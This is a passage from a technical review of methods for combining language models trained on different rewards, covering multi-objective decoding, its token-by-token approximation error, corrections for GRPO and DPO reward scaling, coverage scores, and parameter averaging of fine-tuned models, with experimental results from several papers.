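Each Z_t is close to 1 where the parents agree about the next token and small where they disagree. It is 1 after "Perhaps" and 0.65 after "Yes", because after "Yes" one parent nearly always continues to response 1 and the other to response 2. The whole-response product lowers the probability of "Yes" to account for this later disagreement, but the token-by-token policy chooses the opening before the disagreement appears. Multiplying the probability of "Perhaps" by 1 and that of "Yes" by 0.65, then rescaling once, gives response 4 its correct probability of 0.35.

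The size of the error depends on how the responses divide into tokens, even when the rewards and the parents' probabilities for whole responses stay the same. If responses 1 and 4 shared an opening and responses 2 and 3 shared another, the token-by-token policy would give response 4 a probability of 0.354, compared with the exact value of 0.355.

Robotics researchers faced this problem before multi-objective decoding existed. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) combined a policy for stacking Lego blocks with one for avoiding obstacles by averaging the two policies' estimates of how much reward would follow each action. Their training objective also rewarded the robot for varying its actions, which works like a KL penalty towards a reference policy that acts at random. They proved an upper bound on the loss from combining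 policies this way, which depends on how far the policies diverge. They had no such guarantee for policies trained without the reward for variety.

The averaged estimates are too high wherever the policies conflict. Each estimate is the reward expected if its own policy controls the rest of the episode, and the two policies cannot both be in control. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the error with tasks built for the purpose. In one, a point moves around a plane with three targets. One target gives 1 on the first reward only, another gives 1 on the second only, and the third gives 0.75 on both. With equal weights, the shared target is best, averaging 0.75 against 0.5 for each of the others. The combined policy missed it and headed for the other two, which lay in the same direction. It also failed on harder versions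 with a robot arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged walker. It did well on a grid where the two tasks were compatible, such as moving left and moving up.

Hunt and colleagues derive the exact correction, which subtracts a term for future disagreement from each action's estimate. In the "Yes" and "Perhaps" example, the term is 0.43 for "Yes" and zero for "Perhaps", and subtracting it gives the right answer. Nobody can calculate this term directly in a realistic task, so Hunt and colleagues train a network to predict it. The trained correction led to the shared target in all of these tasks, but it is much harder to learn when there are more than two parents. Long replies may need the correction most, since *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives an error that grows with the number of steps.

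Another remedy is to write several drafts at once. A sequential Monte Carlo method keeps a population of partial texts, scores them as they grow, and replaces the unpromising ones with copies of the better ones. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) reports significant differences between rescaling at each token and rescaling over whole texts, and uses this method to get closer to the whole-text version. For rules like the product, which favour text to which all the models assign high probability, a closer approximation also improved results on the tasks. In Hamidieh and colleagues' models, however, correcting for the rescaling barely changed the summed reward. The "Yes" and "Perhaps" example shows that the error can cancel the whole benefit, but how often this happens in practice has to be measured.

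Decoding can also use value functions, which are networks trained to predict a finished text's reward from a partial text. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) trains one for each reward and needs no parent models. The reference model proposes several continuations, and the method keeps the one with the highest weighted sum of predicted rewards. The predictions can be added because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, but they are not exact because each assumes that the reference model will write the rest of the text. For the "Yes" and "Perhaps" example, sampling in proportion to the reference probability times the exponential of the weighted predictions would give response 4 a probability of 0.350, close to the exact 0.355.

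Son and colleagues recalculate the preference weights before each choice instead of fixing them in advance. They search for the weights that make the available continuations look worst, which shifts importance to whichever reward is scoring badly. With up to ten rewards, this method scored higher on the worst-served reward than the methods they compared it with. Unlike Dai's bargain, it protects the party that is furthest behind, and the weights can change several times within one reply. Units also matter more, because "worst" has no meaning unless the rewards share a scale. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) raises the same concern about decoding with scores from separately trained reward models.

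### When the parents are imperfect

Training never reaches the ideal policy, but the derivation still holds in a modified form. Any parent that gives every response some probability is the ideal policy for *some* reward, namely β times its own log-ratio. As Hamidieh and colleagues point out, the whole-response product is exactly optimal for the weighted sum of these implicit rewards. If a parent's training went wrong, the product uses the reward that parent learned, which may not be the one its trainers intended.

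Errors that barely affect each parent's own score can badly damage the combined policy. With β set to 0.1 in the four-response example, each ideal parent gives the compromise a probability of only 0.7%, but the product of the two still gives it 98%. If training left both parents with a hundredth of the correct probability, about 0.007%, each would lose less than a thousandth of its score on its own training objective (reward minus penalty), and its developers would probably never notice. But the product's probability for the compromise would fall from 98% to 33%, and the combined policy would lose more than half of its score.

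The compromise is a response that neither parent gives often, so it depends on small probabilities. Training sets these least accurately, because a model learns mostly from the responses it samples. A weaker KL penalty makes the inaccuracy worse. The penalty preserves the information about a response with a probability of one in 70 billion, but no training run would ever sample that response.

Shi and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let L be the largest gap, over all responses and parents, between the logarithm of the trained parent's probability and that of the ideal one. Let C be a limit on how far the reference model diverges from any trained or ideal parent. Then the KL divergence from the combined policy to the optimal one satisfies

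$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{combined}}\,\|\,\pi^*\big)\;\le\;2\,e^{C}L.$$

Multiplying by β turns this into a bound on the loss in reward minus penalty. In the example, the factor e^C is about 1.3 when β is 1, but about 1,600 when β is 0.1, which makes the guarantee useless. The exponential is unnecessary. Hamidieh and colleagues prove that if the weighted implicit rewards are within ε of the true summed reward for every response, apart from a constant for each prompt, the loss is at most 2ε. Errors of size L in the log-probabilities give an ε of at most βL, so the loss is at most 2βL and the divergence is at most 2L.

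Both results depend on the largest error over every possible response, which nobody can measure in a language model. An average over sampled responses is measurable, and Hamidieh and colleagues show that it is usually a good guide. It fails when the sample misses a rare response with a very large error, such as one that exploits a flaw in the reward. Both results also apply to the whole-response product, so decoding token by token adds further error.

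### The experiments of 2024

Shi and colleagues tested multi-objective decoding on several tasks, mostly with models of about 7 billion parameters. In one task, they trained two copies of Llama 2 to summarise Reddit posts, rewarding one for the quality of the summary and the other for faithfulness to the post. They combined the two models using eleven settings of the preference weights. The results were generally better than those of both parameter averaging and direct training on the summed reward.

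In theory, nothing can beat a perfectly trained policy on the summed reward minus the penalty. The result has two likely explanations. Direct training may have stopped short of the ideal policy, since each run lasted only 100 batches, or the combined model may have earned more reward by moving further from the reference model. Shi and colleagues could not check the second explanation because their method always picks the top token, which leaves no distribution whose KL divergence they could measure. They instead published sample texts as evidence that the model had not drifted far.

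The assistant experiment used three rewards, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal preference weights, the summed reward was 0.44 for multi-objective decoding and 0.39 for parameter averaging. This difference is the 12.8% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. The percentage has no clear meaning, because adding a constant to every reward would change the percentage without changing any behaviour.

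A better comparison uses the parents' own scores to calculate the expected score of a lottery over the parents with the same weights, and the score of the best parent alone. Each row below scores the models by the preference weights in its first column.

| Weights: helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | Multi-objective decoding | Parameter averaging | Lottery over the parents | Best parent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
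| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.35 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.27 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Equal | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
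| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.06 | 1.37 |

Multi-objective decoding beats parameter averaging in seven of the ten mixtures and the lottery in nearly all of them. But in every mixture, one of the three parents alone earns a higher summed reward than multi-objective decoding. With equal weights, for example, the humour parent does, scoring −0.11, 0.45 and 1.64 on the three rewards, an average of 0.66.

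The theory permits this, because the product maximises reward minus the penalty. Where the parents change the reference model's probabilities in opposite directions, the changes cancel and the product moves closer to the reference model, which lowers both the reward and the penalty. Without measuring the divergence, we can't tell whether the lower penalty made up for the lost reward.

These scores also show little sign of compromise. With equal weights, decoding scored 0.15 on helpfulness, 0.50 on harmlessness and 0.67 on humour. A lottery that used the helpfulness parent 27% of the time, the harmlessness parent 40% and the humour parent 33% would score 0.15, 0.49 and 0.67. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, a lottery with shares of 35%, 51% and 14% would match decoding on helpfulness and harmlessness and beat it on humour, by 0.39 to 0.32.

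Shi and colleagues combined the assistants two at a time and found that decoding beat parameter averaging for every pair of rewards. Direct training did better than decoding on the pair of harmlessness and humour. The parents for these two rewards don't obviously conflict, since each has a positive score on the other's reward, whereas the helpfulness parent scores −1.15 on harmlessness. Imperfect parents are therefore at least as plausible an explanation as the token-by-token error, but no experiment separated the two. Direct training also did slightly better in a test on safe and helpful answers, where the parents learned from ranked pairs of answers instead of a reward model.

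The best result for decoding came from parents that Shi and colleagues had deliberately undertrained. They trained three copies of Mistral 7B, each with a different reward (helpfulness, complexity or length), stopped early, and combined the copies with equal weights. With the KL penalty, the combination beat all three parents on all five qualities measured, averaging 59.5 against 59.0 for the best parent and 57.8 for parameter averaging. The combination beat each parent even on that parent's own reward, which suggests that the parents had separate errors that partly cancelled, or that each had learned something useful to the others. The margins over the best parent were below one point, on 200 prompts. With two of the three other penalties tried, one parent had a higher average than the combination.

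The last experiment combined models of different sizes, which parameter averaging could not do. It used a coding model with 7 billion parameters and two general assistants with 13 billion each, one of them trained for safety. With weights of 0.75 for the coding model, 0.10 for the safety-trained assistant and 0.15 for the other assistant, the combination solved 45.1% of a set of coding problems. The coding model alone solved 41.7%, and each assistant solved less than 28%. The combination also beat all three models on a set of varied reasoning problems.

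The paper's headline gains of 7.9% to 33.3% compare this combination only with the smaller coding model. The largest gain was in school mathematics, where the score rose from 33 to 44, but the better of the two assistants scored 49.5 by itself. The results also depended heavily on the weights given to each model. With nearly equal weights, the combination solved only 22% of the coding problems, fewer than any of the individual models solved.

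This experiment is the furthest from a test of merged utility functions. Two of the parents learned from ranked answers and the third from examples of good code, so there was no explicit summed reward, and no policy trained directly on one, to compare with. The parents also had different reference models, so the product of their output probabilities maximises the weighted sum of their implicit rewards while staying close to a blend of those starting points, which nobody had chosen as a standard of good behaviour.

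## Combined policies compared with policies trained on the summed reward

Shi and colleagues compared the rewards earned by combined models and directly trained ones, but they could not measure how similarly the two kinds of model behaved. Hamidieh and colleagues combine parent models by the same product rule, train a separate policy on each summed reward, and measure how far its output probabilities are from those of the combined policy. They compare this difference with the difference between two policies trained directly on the same reward.

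### Parents, summed rewards and yardsticks

The parent policies come from three training methods. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the model writes replies, a second network estimates the expected reward, and training raises the probability of replies that score above the estimate, in steps of limited size. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no second network and instead samples a group of replies to one prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses existing pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, so the model does not learn from replies it writes during training.

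| Training method | Parents | Rewards | Summed rewards tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20 | Formulas that score the text | 32 |
| DPO | 20 | The same formulas | 32 |
| PPO | 4 | Public reward models | 8 |
| PPO | 2 | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 3 |
| GRPO | 2 | Correct answers and length, on mathematics problems | 3 |
| GRPO | 2 | Correctness and short thinking, when calling software tools | 4 |

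The formulas measure features such as vocabulary diversity, formality and sentence length. The parents trained on them are copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each sum combines 2 to 16 of the formulas, with preference weights that range from heavily favoring one reward to weighting all of them equally.

Hamidieh and colleagues either use the preference weights as the mixing coefficients, in line with the theory, or estimate the coefficients without access to the weights. To estimate them, they score sample replies with the summed reward and find the combination of the parents' log-ratios that best predicts those scores. They first subtract each prompt's average, which doesn't change the ideal policy. About 100 prompts with four replies each give nearly the same coefficients as the full sample.

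The main measure of success is recovery, the share of the directly trained policy's gain in reward that the combined policy achieves:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{r(\pi_{\text{combined}})-r(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{r(\pi_{\text{direct}})-r(\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

On the recovery scale, the reference model scores 0 and the directly trained policy scores 1. A combined policy scores above 1 if it earned more reward than the directly trained one, but this may only mean that it moved further from the reference model. The reward error is the absolute difference between the recovery and 1. For behaviour, Hamidieh and colleagues use the relative KL divergence introduced earlier, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for the reference model.

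### Reward and behaviour on summed rewards

The mathematics results are the easiest to interpret because they show the two rewards separately. On the MATH problems, the combined policies came within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained policies' accuracy and within 15 tokens of their average length. A recovery score alone could hide a poor balance between the rewards, such as very short replies offsetting wrong answers. These figures rule that out, at least for two rewards and three settings of the preference weights.

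When the parents were trained by PPO on reward models, the median recovery was between 0.78 and 1.08. On all 11 summed rewards, the combined policy was closer to the directly trained policy than either the reference model or the top parent (the one with the largest preference weight) was. The top parent is the harder comparison because a single parent can score well on a sum that consists mostly of its own reward.

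Results for the 20 formulas were more mixed. The plain product fell short, by more when the sum included more rewards. Correcting for strength raised recovery to between 0.83 and 1.00, with a median reward error between 0.19 and 0.28. A second direct training run differed from the first by 0.12 to 0.17. On the nine sums with a second GRPO run, the corrected product and the second run both had a median error of 0.12, though the second run came closer on six.

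But with the GRPO parents, the top parent alone did about as well as the product, so the rewards in those 32 results are weak evidence that combining the parents achieved anything one parent could not. Behaviour is better evidence, because on all 32 sums the product was closer to the directly trained policy than the reference model was.

The DPO parents failed that test. The corrected product earned about the right reward, but it was closer than the reference model to the policy trained on the summed reward for only 13 of the 32 sums. Without the correction, the product was closer but its reward was too low, and no single strength gave both a good distance and the right reward.

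The comparison is difficult partly because policies trained on the summed reward differ from run to run. Two DPO runs on the same summed reward have a KL divergence of 0.54 per token between them, compared with 0.69 between the reference model and the first run, so repeating the training covers only about a fifth of the distance from the reference model to the first run. This is probably because DPO constrains the model only on a fixed set of replies from the reference model. Many policies fit the comparisons between those replies about equally well but can differ widely in the replies they write.

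This is worse than an ordinary measurement error for two parties who want a particular successor. If direct training on the summed reward they agreed on can produce either of two quite different policies, their agreement settles how the successor will score but not how it will behave.

### Training that discards the scale of a reward

The plain product came out too weak with the formulas because GRPO and DPO discard the size of the reward. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, set out the calculation. For a group of G replies with rewards r₁ to r_G, GRPO gives reply i the advantage

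$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

The advantage sets how strongly training raises or lowers the reply's probability. The scale of the rewards doesn't affect it, as with the standardised rewards described earlier. If a group has only two replies, the better one gets +1 and the other −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or by 100. DPO also keeps only which reply won. PPO, as Hamidieh and colleagues used it, keeps the scale, which explains why the reward-model parents needed no correction.

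Suppose k rewards are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 1/√k, because their variations partly cancel. GRPO divides the average by this standard deviation, which makes the training signal for the directly trained policy √k times as strong. Averaging the parents' log-ratios also shrinks them, but the product rule doesn't scale them back up. With four uncorrelated rewards and equal preference weights, the product is therefore half as strong as the directly trained policy.

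Hamidieh and colleagues therefore multiply the combined log-ratio by a factor γ:

$$\log\pi_{\text{combined}}=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+\gamma\sum_i\lambda_i\left(\log\pi_i-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)+\text{constant}.$$

The scaling factor γ is chosen to make the combined log-ratio about as large as a typical parent's. Calculating it requires only the parents' log-ratios on sample replies, with no training on the summed reward. For k unrelated parents of equal size with equal coefficients, γ is √k. For two unrelated parents with coefficients of 0.85 and 0.15, it is only 1.16. For identical parents it is 1, since averaging identical log-ratios doesn't shrink them. In the experiments, γ stayed close to the value for unrelated parents up to about four rewards, then fell below it because the log-ratios overlap when there are more parents.

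Conflicting rewards need a larger factor. *CorrGRPO* points out that the variance of a sum of rewards is the sum of all their variances and covariances, so negative correlations reduce the standard deviation that GRPO divides by and enlarge the training step. In the toy case with replies A, B and C, each reward has a standard deviation of 0.42 under the reference model, but their equally weighted sum has a standard deviation of 0.09. If training divided each reward by its standard deviation, it would weight the sum 4.4 times as heavily as the product of the parents does. With the parents unchanged, the directly trained policy would give the compromise C a probability of 98%, compared with 58% under the plain product.

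Both policies in this example correctly rank C first. Multiplying by γ is the same as dividing β by γ, so 58% is correct for the original penalty, while 98% would be correct only if someone had chosen a penalty 4.4 times weaker, and nobody did.

The tool-calling experiment shows the same mismatch in the other direction, because its preference weights, 1 for correctness and w for short thinking, added up to more than one. Direct training divided the summed reward by its standard deviation, but the plain product used the full weights as exponents. If w is 4 and the two rewards are uncorrelated and equally spread, the product optimizes the summed reward about four times as strongly as direct training does. At the two largest values of w, the combined policy overshot, thinking for less time than the directly trained one. With the correction, it was closer to the directly trained policy than either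 parent was at every value of w, although it recovered less of the reward as w grew.

A single factor cannot fully correct for GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The standard deviation differs between prompts, so prompts on which the rewards conflict get a stronger push than prompts on which they agree. The division also changes the balance between the parents' rewards. If the first reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 on some prompt and the second has one of 0.5, GRPO gives each parent an equally strong push. A product with equal coefficients then counts a unit of the first reward five times as heavily as a unit of the second, whereas direct training would weight them equally. The correction is exact only when the parents' rewards have the same standard deviation.

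The GRPO parents also depart from the theory in their penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that the usual GRPO penalty, when it enters the training loss directly, acts like a KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. The product rule does not hold for that penalty. The parents trained on the 20 formulas had a penalty in the loss. Their product still came closer than the reference model on every sum, but the proof for ideal parents does not explain this empirical success.

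### The gap between tokens and whole replies

Hamidieh and colleagues also decode one token at a time, so their combined policies differ from the whole-reply product. They measured the difference for three sums, of 2, 4 and 8 formulas, using parents trained with GRPO. For each prompt, they sampled 64 replies of up to 96 tokens from the token-by-token policy. They reweighted each reply by the product of the totals Z_t along it, which converts the sample into one from the whole-reply product.

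The KL divergence between the two policies, in natural-log units (nats), was 0.62 for two rewards and 2.72 for eight rewards with the strength correction. A divergence of 0.69 nats means that the first policy gives its own replies, on average, about twice the probability that the second gives them. But the reweighting changed the summed reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations. It also moved the policy further from the directly trained one in all six settings. For eight rewards without the correction, for example, the relative divergence rose from 0.45 to 0.61.

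This may be because direct training does not reach the ideal policy either, so moving closer to the ideal can mean moving away from the trained network. The measurement is also rough in the hardest setting, where a few replies made up so much of the total that the 64 samples were only about as informative as seven.

A larger test found effects on the task itself. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, combined DPO-trained copies of a small Gemma 4 model from Google and corrected the token-by-token error as follows:

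1. Write several complete replies with the token-by-token policy, recording the product of the totals Z_t for each.
2. Start with the first reply as the current choice.
3. Compare it with the next reply. If the newcomer's product is higher, switch to it. If it is lower, switch with a probability equal to the ratio of the two products.
4. Continue through all the replies and return the last choice.

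The procedure does not require the constant that rescales the whole-reply product, which cancels in the ratio. With more replies, the result approaches the whole-reply product. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that, for any number of replies, it is at least as close to that product as the result of a common alternative, which picks one reply at random in proportion to the recorded products.

They first used it on school mathematics, with one parent trained for accuracy and the other for brevity. The average gap between the token-by-token policy and the whole-reply product was at least 0.74 nats when accuracy had a coefficient of 0.25, 1.64 nats at 0.5 and 1.33 nats at 0.75. Choosing among 17 replies raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and shortened the replies by 16 to 42 tokens. Choosing among three gave most of the gain in accuracy and, in a small timing test, took 16 to 20% longer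 than producing a single reply.

On conversations with helpfulness and harmlessness as the rewards, the gap was at least 0.06 to 0.28 nats. The correction made replies more harmless but less helpful, and the weighted sum of the two scores fell at two of the three settings. The correction favours replies on which the parent policies disagree little during generation, and these may not be the replies with the highest scores.

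The error builds up over a reply. Kurennoy and colleagues listed every continuation of up to four tokens from the middle of a mathematics answer, using only the eight most likely tokens at each step, and found an average gap of just 0.0013 nats at equal coefficients. In a constructed case where the same small conflict repeats many times, the number of candidate replies needed to remove the error grows exponentially with the reply's length.

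Kurennoy and colleagues' correction brings the combination closer to the theoretical target, but they did not compare their results with a policy trained on the summed reward. Hamidieh and colleagues instead measured the distance to a trained network. The two sets of results are compatible, but they leave no support for the claim that token-by-token decoding is the main reason the combined policies fall short.

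### Many rewards, few directions

Hamidieh and colleagues used effective rank to measure how many directions their 20 GRPO parents had moved in. The effective rank is 20 if the parents vary equally along 20 independent directions and 1 if they all vary along a single line. It was 19.4 for the changes in parameters but only 6.3 for the log-ratios on sample replies, about half the figure for the rewards themselves. Nearly all the parents had moved along one shared direction, and this shared movement included a change in reply length.

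Other research has found simple structure in language models' outputs and in how training changes their parameters. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, tabulated models' scores for many replies to many prompts and found that a table with far fewer independent directions reproduces them well. They could also generate a reply to one prompt from a linear combination of the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across eight models and five training algorithms, keeping only the strongest direction of each matrix of parameter changes reproduced nearly all of the improvement in reasoning. One training run can therefore make a simple change to a network, even though runs on different rewards change the parameters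 in nearly unrelated ways.

Hamidieh and colleagues ran a more direct test on ten further parents, trained by PPO on ten reward models from different groups. They held out each parent in turn. The other nine rewards explained a median of 50% of the variation in its reward, and the other nine log-ratios explained a median of 88% of the variation in its log-ratio.

The two percentages, 88% and 50%, would be equal if the parents were ideal policies. An ideal parent's log-ratio is its reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt, so the same combinations would fit the log-ratios and the rewards equally well. The difference means that training changed the parents in shared ways that their rewards do not explain.

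Hamidieh and colleagues welcome this finding because it lets them predict the result of training on a reward that is not a sum of the old ones. They suggest that this kind of training mostly reweights things the reference model already does. But the finding also makes it harder to tell whether utilities can be merged. A combined policy may resemble the directly trained one because it has combined the right rewards in the right proportions, or because almost any policy trained this way ends up with, say, longer replies.

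For each of the ten held-out parents, they also tried a product that gave the other nine equal coefficients, regardless of the held-out reward. Its output probabilities were as close to the held-out parent's as those of the product with fitted coefficients, though it recovered somewhat less of the reward (0.50 compared with 0.56). In this set, then, most of the resemblance in behaviour did not depend on getting the proportions right. Repeating the comparison on summed rewards, with deliberately wrong preference weights, would show how much of the agreement there depends on using the agreed weights.

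### Predicting when the combination will fail

Before combining parents for a new reward, one can check whether they have moved in the directions that the reward calls for. Hamidieh and colleagues fit the reward with the parents' log-ratios on some sample replies, then test the fit on replies to other prompts. Their coverage score is the share of the reward's variation that the fit explains:

$$\text{coverage}=1-\frac{\sum\left(\tilde r-\beta\sum_i\lambda_i\tilde\phi_i\right)^2}{\sum\tilde r^2}.$$

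Here r̃ is a reply's reward and φ̃ᵢ is parent i's log-ratio for it, each minus its average for the prompt. A score of 1 means some combination of the parents reproduces the reward exactly on those replies, while a score near zero means the parents are little or no help in predicting it.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the score by holding out each parent and predicting it from the rest. For the 20 formulas, the dividing line between high and low coverage was 0.3. The ten reward models all scored below 0.3 on the version of the score used for them, so the researchers split them at the median. The recoveries and distances below are medians.

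| Parents | Coverage | Recovery | Relative KL divergence | Closer than the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, formulas | High | 0.55 | 0.47 | 9 of 9 |
| GRPO, formulas | Low | 0.22 | 1.04 | 5 of 11 |
| DPO, formulas | High | 0.69 | 1.28 | 3 of 9 |
| DPO, formulas | Low | 0.29 | 2.01 | 0 of 11 |
| PPO, ten reward models | High | 0.60 | 0.64 | 4 of 5 |
| PPO, ten reward models | Low | 0.43 | 0.99 | 3 of 5 |

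Within each set, rewards with higher coverage tended to have lower reward error, with rank correlations from −0.71 to −0.81. But high coverage did not guarantee a good match. The reward error for high-coverage rewards was about 0.45, compared with about 0.2 for summed rewards. With DPO parents, even high coverage rarely made the combined policy a closer match than the reference model.

Increasing the strength γ doesn't supply a missing direction. With GRPO parents, raising γ from 0.5 to 2 increased the median recovery from 0.18 to 0.64 for rewards with high coverage. For rewards with low coverage, the median reached only 0.26, and the policy drifted further from its target. Even when Hamidieh and colleagues used the target policy to choose the best γ for each reward, the combined policies recovered 0.60 of the gain for rewards with low coverage, against 1.04 for the others.

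The score can also underestimate recovery. Each of the four public reward models in the first PPO set had coverage near zero when held out, but the other three parents still recovered between 0.56 and 0.83 of the gain because these reward models largely agree with one another. A low score is therefore a reason for caution within a set of parents, but no threshold applies across sets.

Hamidieh and colleagues combined twelve parent image generators, and the combination recovered more than half of the held-out parent's gain on 9 of 13 rewards. They fitted the coefficients to the held-out parent itself, so the result measures only what a combination of the twelve could express. They also used only three prompts.

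The combined policies predicted the target best when the rewards were closely related. In that case, the target was a policy trained on a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and the five parents were trained on smaller reward models from the same family, built from the same human preference data. The combination recovered the whole gain. On 325 of 347 prompts, it was closer to the target than a second training run was. Combining nine parents trained on other groups' reward models recovered only 0.60 of the gain. Combining all 14 parents recovered 0.88, less than the best single parent did.

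## Averaging the parameters of reward-trained models

Averaging the parents' parameters avoids running every parent for each token. But the formula for the ideal policy is about probabilities, not parameters, so it gives no reason to expect that averaging two networks' parameters will maximise anything. The evidence for averaging comes mostly from experiments.

### From separate runs to a menu of models

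Rame and colleagues took the name "rewarded soups" from "model soups", an earlier method that averages networks trained for the same goal with different settings. In a rewarded soup the settings stay the same and the goals differ. The procedure has three steps:

1. Starting from one shared model, fine-tune a separate copy on each reward.
2. Average the copies' parameters using many different mixing coefficients, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
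3. Score each average on held-out examples with the reward the user cares about, and keep the best one.

Only the first step involves training, so nobody has to choose preference weights until the parent models have been trained. Dai's two AIs must agree on weights before they build a successor, whereas parties with a soup could look through a range of finished models, each with measured scores, and bargain over which one to keep.

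Rame and colleagues base the method on two working hypotheses. Let R_k(θ) be the average value of reward k that a network with parameters θ earns, and let θᵢ be the parameters of the parent trained on reward i. The first hypothesis is that, for every reward k and every set of mixing coefficients that add up to one,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i\,R_k(\theta_i).$$

The right-hand side is the expected reward of a lottery that gives each prompt to parent i with probability λᵢ. Under the hypothesis, an averaged network does at least as well as this lottery on every reward. Rame and colleagues call this linear mode connectivity, an older term that usually means that a single measure of performance does not collapse along the straight line between two sets of parameters. Their version is stricter because it allows no dip below the lottery on any reward.

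The second hypothesis is that the averages cover the whole Pareto front. Neither hypothesis implies the other. In the toy case with replies A, B and C, the lottery earned 0.54 on each reward and the directly trained policy earned 0.62. An averaged network that earned 0.55 on each would satisfy the first hypothesis and fail the second. Conversely, if the front has a dent between the parents, averages that lie on the dented part will earn less than the lottery and so fail the first hypothesis, even if the averages cover the whole front.

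The earlier guarantee that some λ is optimal for any preference weights w follows from the second hypothesis. Rame and colleagues call it Lemma 1. In symbols, some λ satisfies

$$\sum_i w_iR_i\Big(\sum_j\lambda_j\theta_j\Big)=\max_{\theta}\sum_i w_iR_i(\theta).$$

Some network has the highest weighted sum of rewards. The weights are positive, so that network must be on the Pareto front, since a network that was better on one reward and no worse on the others would have a higher sum. By hypothesis, some parameter average earns the same rewards as that network, so it also has the highest sum. The lemma holds for any family of models that covers the front, and the only uncertainty about averaging is whether the hypothesis is true.

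### The results of 2023

The averages scored above the straight line between their parent models' scores, as the first hypothesis requires. The true front is unknown, so Rame and colleagues tested the second hypothesis by comparing the averages with policies trained on the summed reward. For several tasks they trained only one such policy, with equal preference weights, so a close match there means that averaging did as well as one particular way of training on the sum.

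The most detailed comparisons used two tasks, summarising text and writing captions for pictures. LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, wrote the summaries, and one reward scored their completeness while another scored their factual accuracy. The caption rewards were two formulas, BLEU1 and ROUGE, that count words shared with human-written captions. Rame and colleagues compared whole fronts by measuring the area between each front and a point that represents the best outcome on both rewards, so a smaller area is better.

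| Task | Area for averaged parents | Area for direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Picture captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Direct training was ahead by about 7% on the news articles, and averaging was ahead by less than 1% on the Reddit posts. Two runs of the same training may differ by as much. The summarising models wrote at most 32 tokens at a time during training, so these results provide little evidence about long answers.

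The summaries of one news article, about vigilantes in Malawi who killed people they suspected of being vampires, changed with the mixing coefficient. The completeness parent's summary covered the killings and the areas that the United Nations and the US embassy had declared off limits. The accuracy parent wrote only that vigilante violence had caused panic and death. Averages weighted towards the completeness parent gave the number of deaths, nine, which appeared in neither parent's summary. A lottery between those two summaries could not have produced that detail, so for this one article, at least, averaging did something other than switch between the parents' replies.

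LLaMA-7B also answered technical questions, reviewed films and acted as an assistant, and on these tasks the averaged models earned roughly the same rewards as the directly trained policy. But most of the reward models scored the same thing, whether an answer was adequate, and differed mainly in their architecture and training. The results are therefore weak evidence about averaging models trained on conflicting rewards.

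The advice to set λ equal to w is based on the caption experiment, where, for every preference weight tried, this choice came close to the best result any λ could give. Rame and colleagues also averaged five networks, one for each of five caption formulas. The average beat the starting network on every formula except the one the starting network had already been trained to maximise. Averaging still worked when the networks were trained for twice as long.

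The captions also provide the clearest evidence against the second hypothesis. Rame and colleagues took the policy trained directly on the equally weighted sum and averaged it with each of the two parents. The new averages lay beyond the front formed by averaging the two parents, which would be impossible if that front were already optimal. They suggested adding a few directly trained policies to the mix when the budget allows, and a later method called Bone Soup develops this idea.

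In the image-generation experiment, both rewards came from models of aesthetic taste, and averaging gave better trade-offs between them than direct training. Direct training did better when a third reward was added, the score from a detector of unsafe images. This reward conflicted with the other two because the detector flagged low-quality images less often. Direct training also did better on captions when the rewards were BLEU1 and METEOR. The model trained on METEOR did worse on all the other caption metrics.

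Another test used a simulated humanoid, whose reward was its speed minus α times the sum of its squared actions, a penalty on violent movement. One parent was trained with α at 0 and the other with α at 1. Because the penalty enters the reward linearly, training directly on the equally weighted sum of the two rewards is the same as training with α at 0.5. The policy trained this way again scored slightly above the averages, though the averages beat the lottery.

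One task was to find a described object in a picture, with separate rewards for small, medium and large objects. Training directly on all three rewards produced a network about as good as the starting one, and so did averaging the three parent networks with equal weights.

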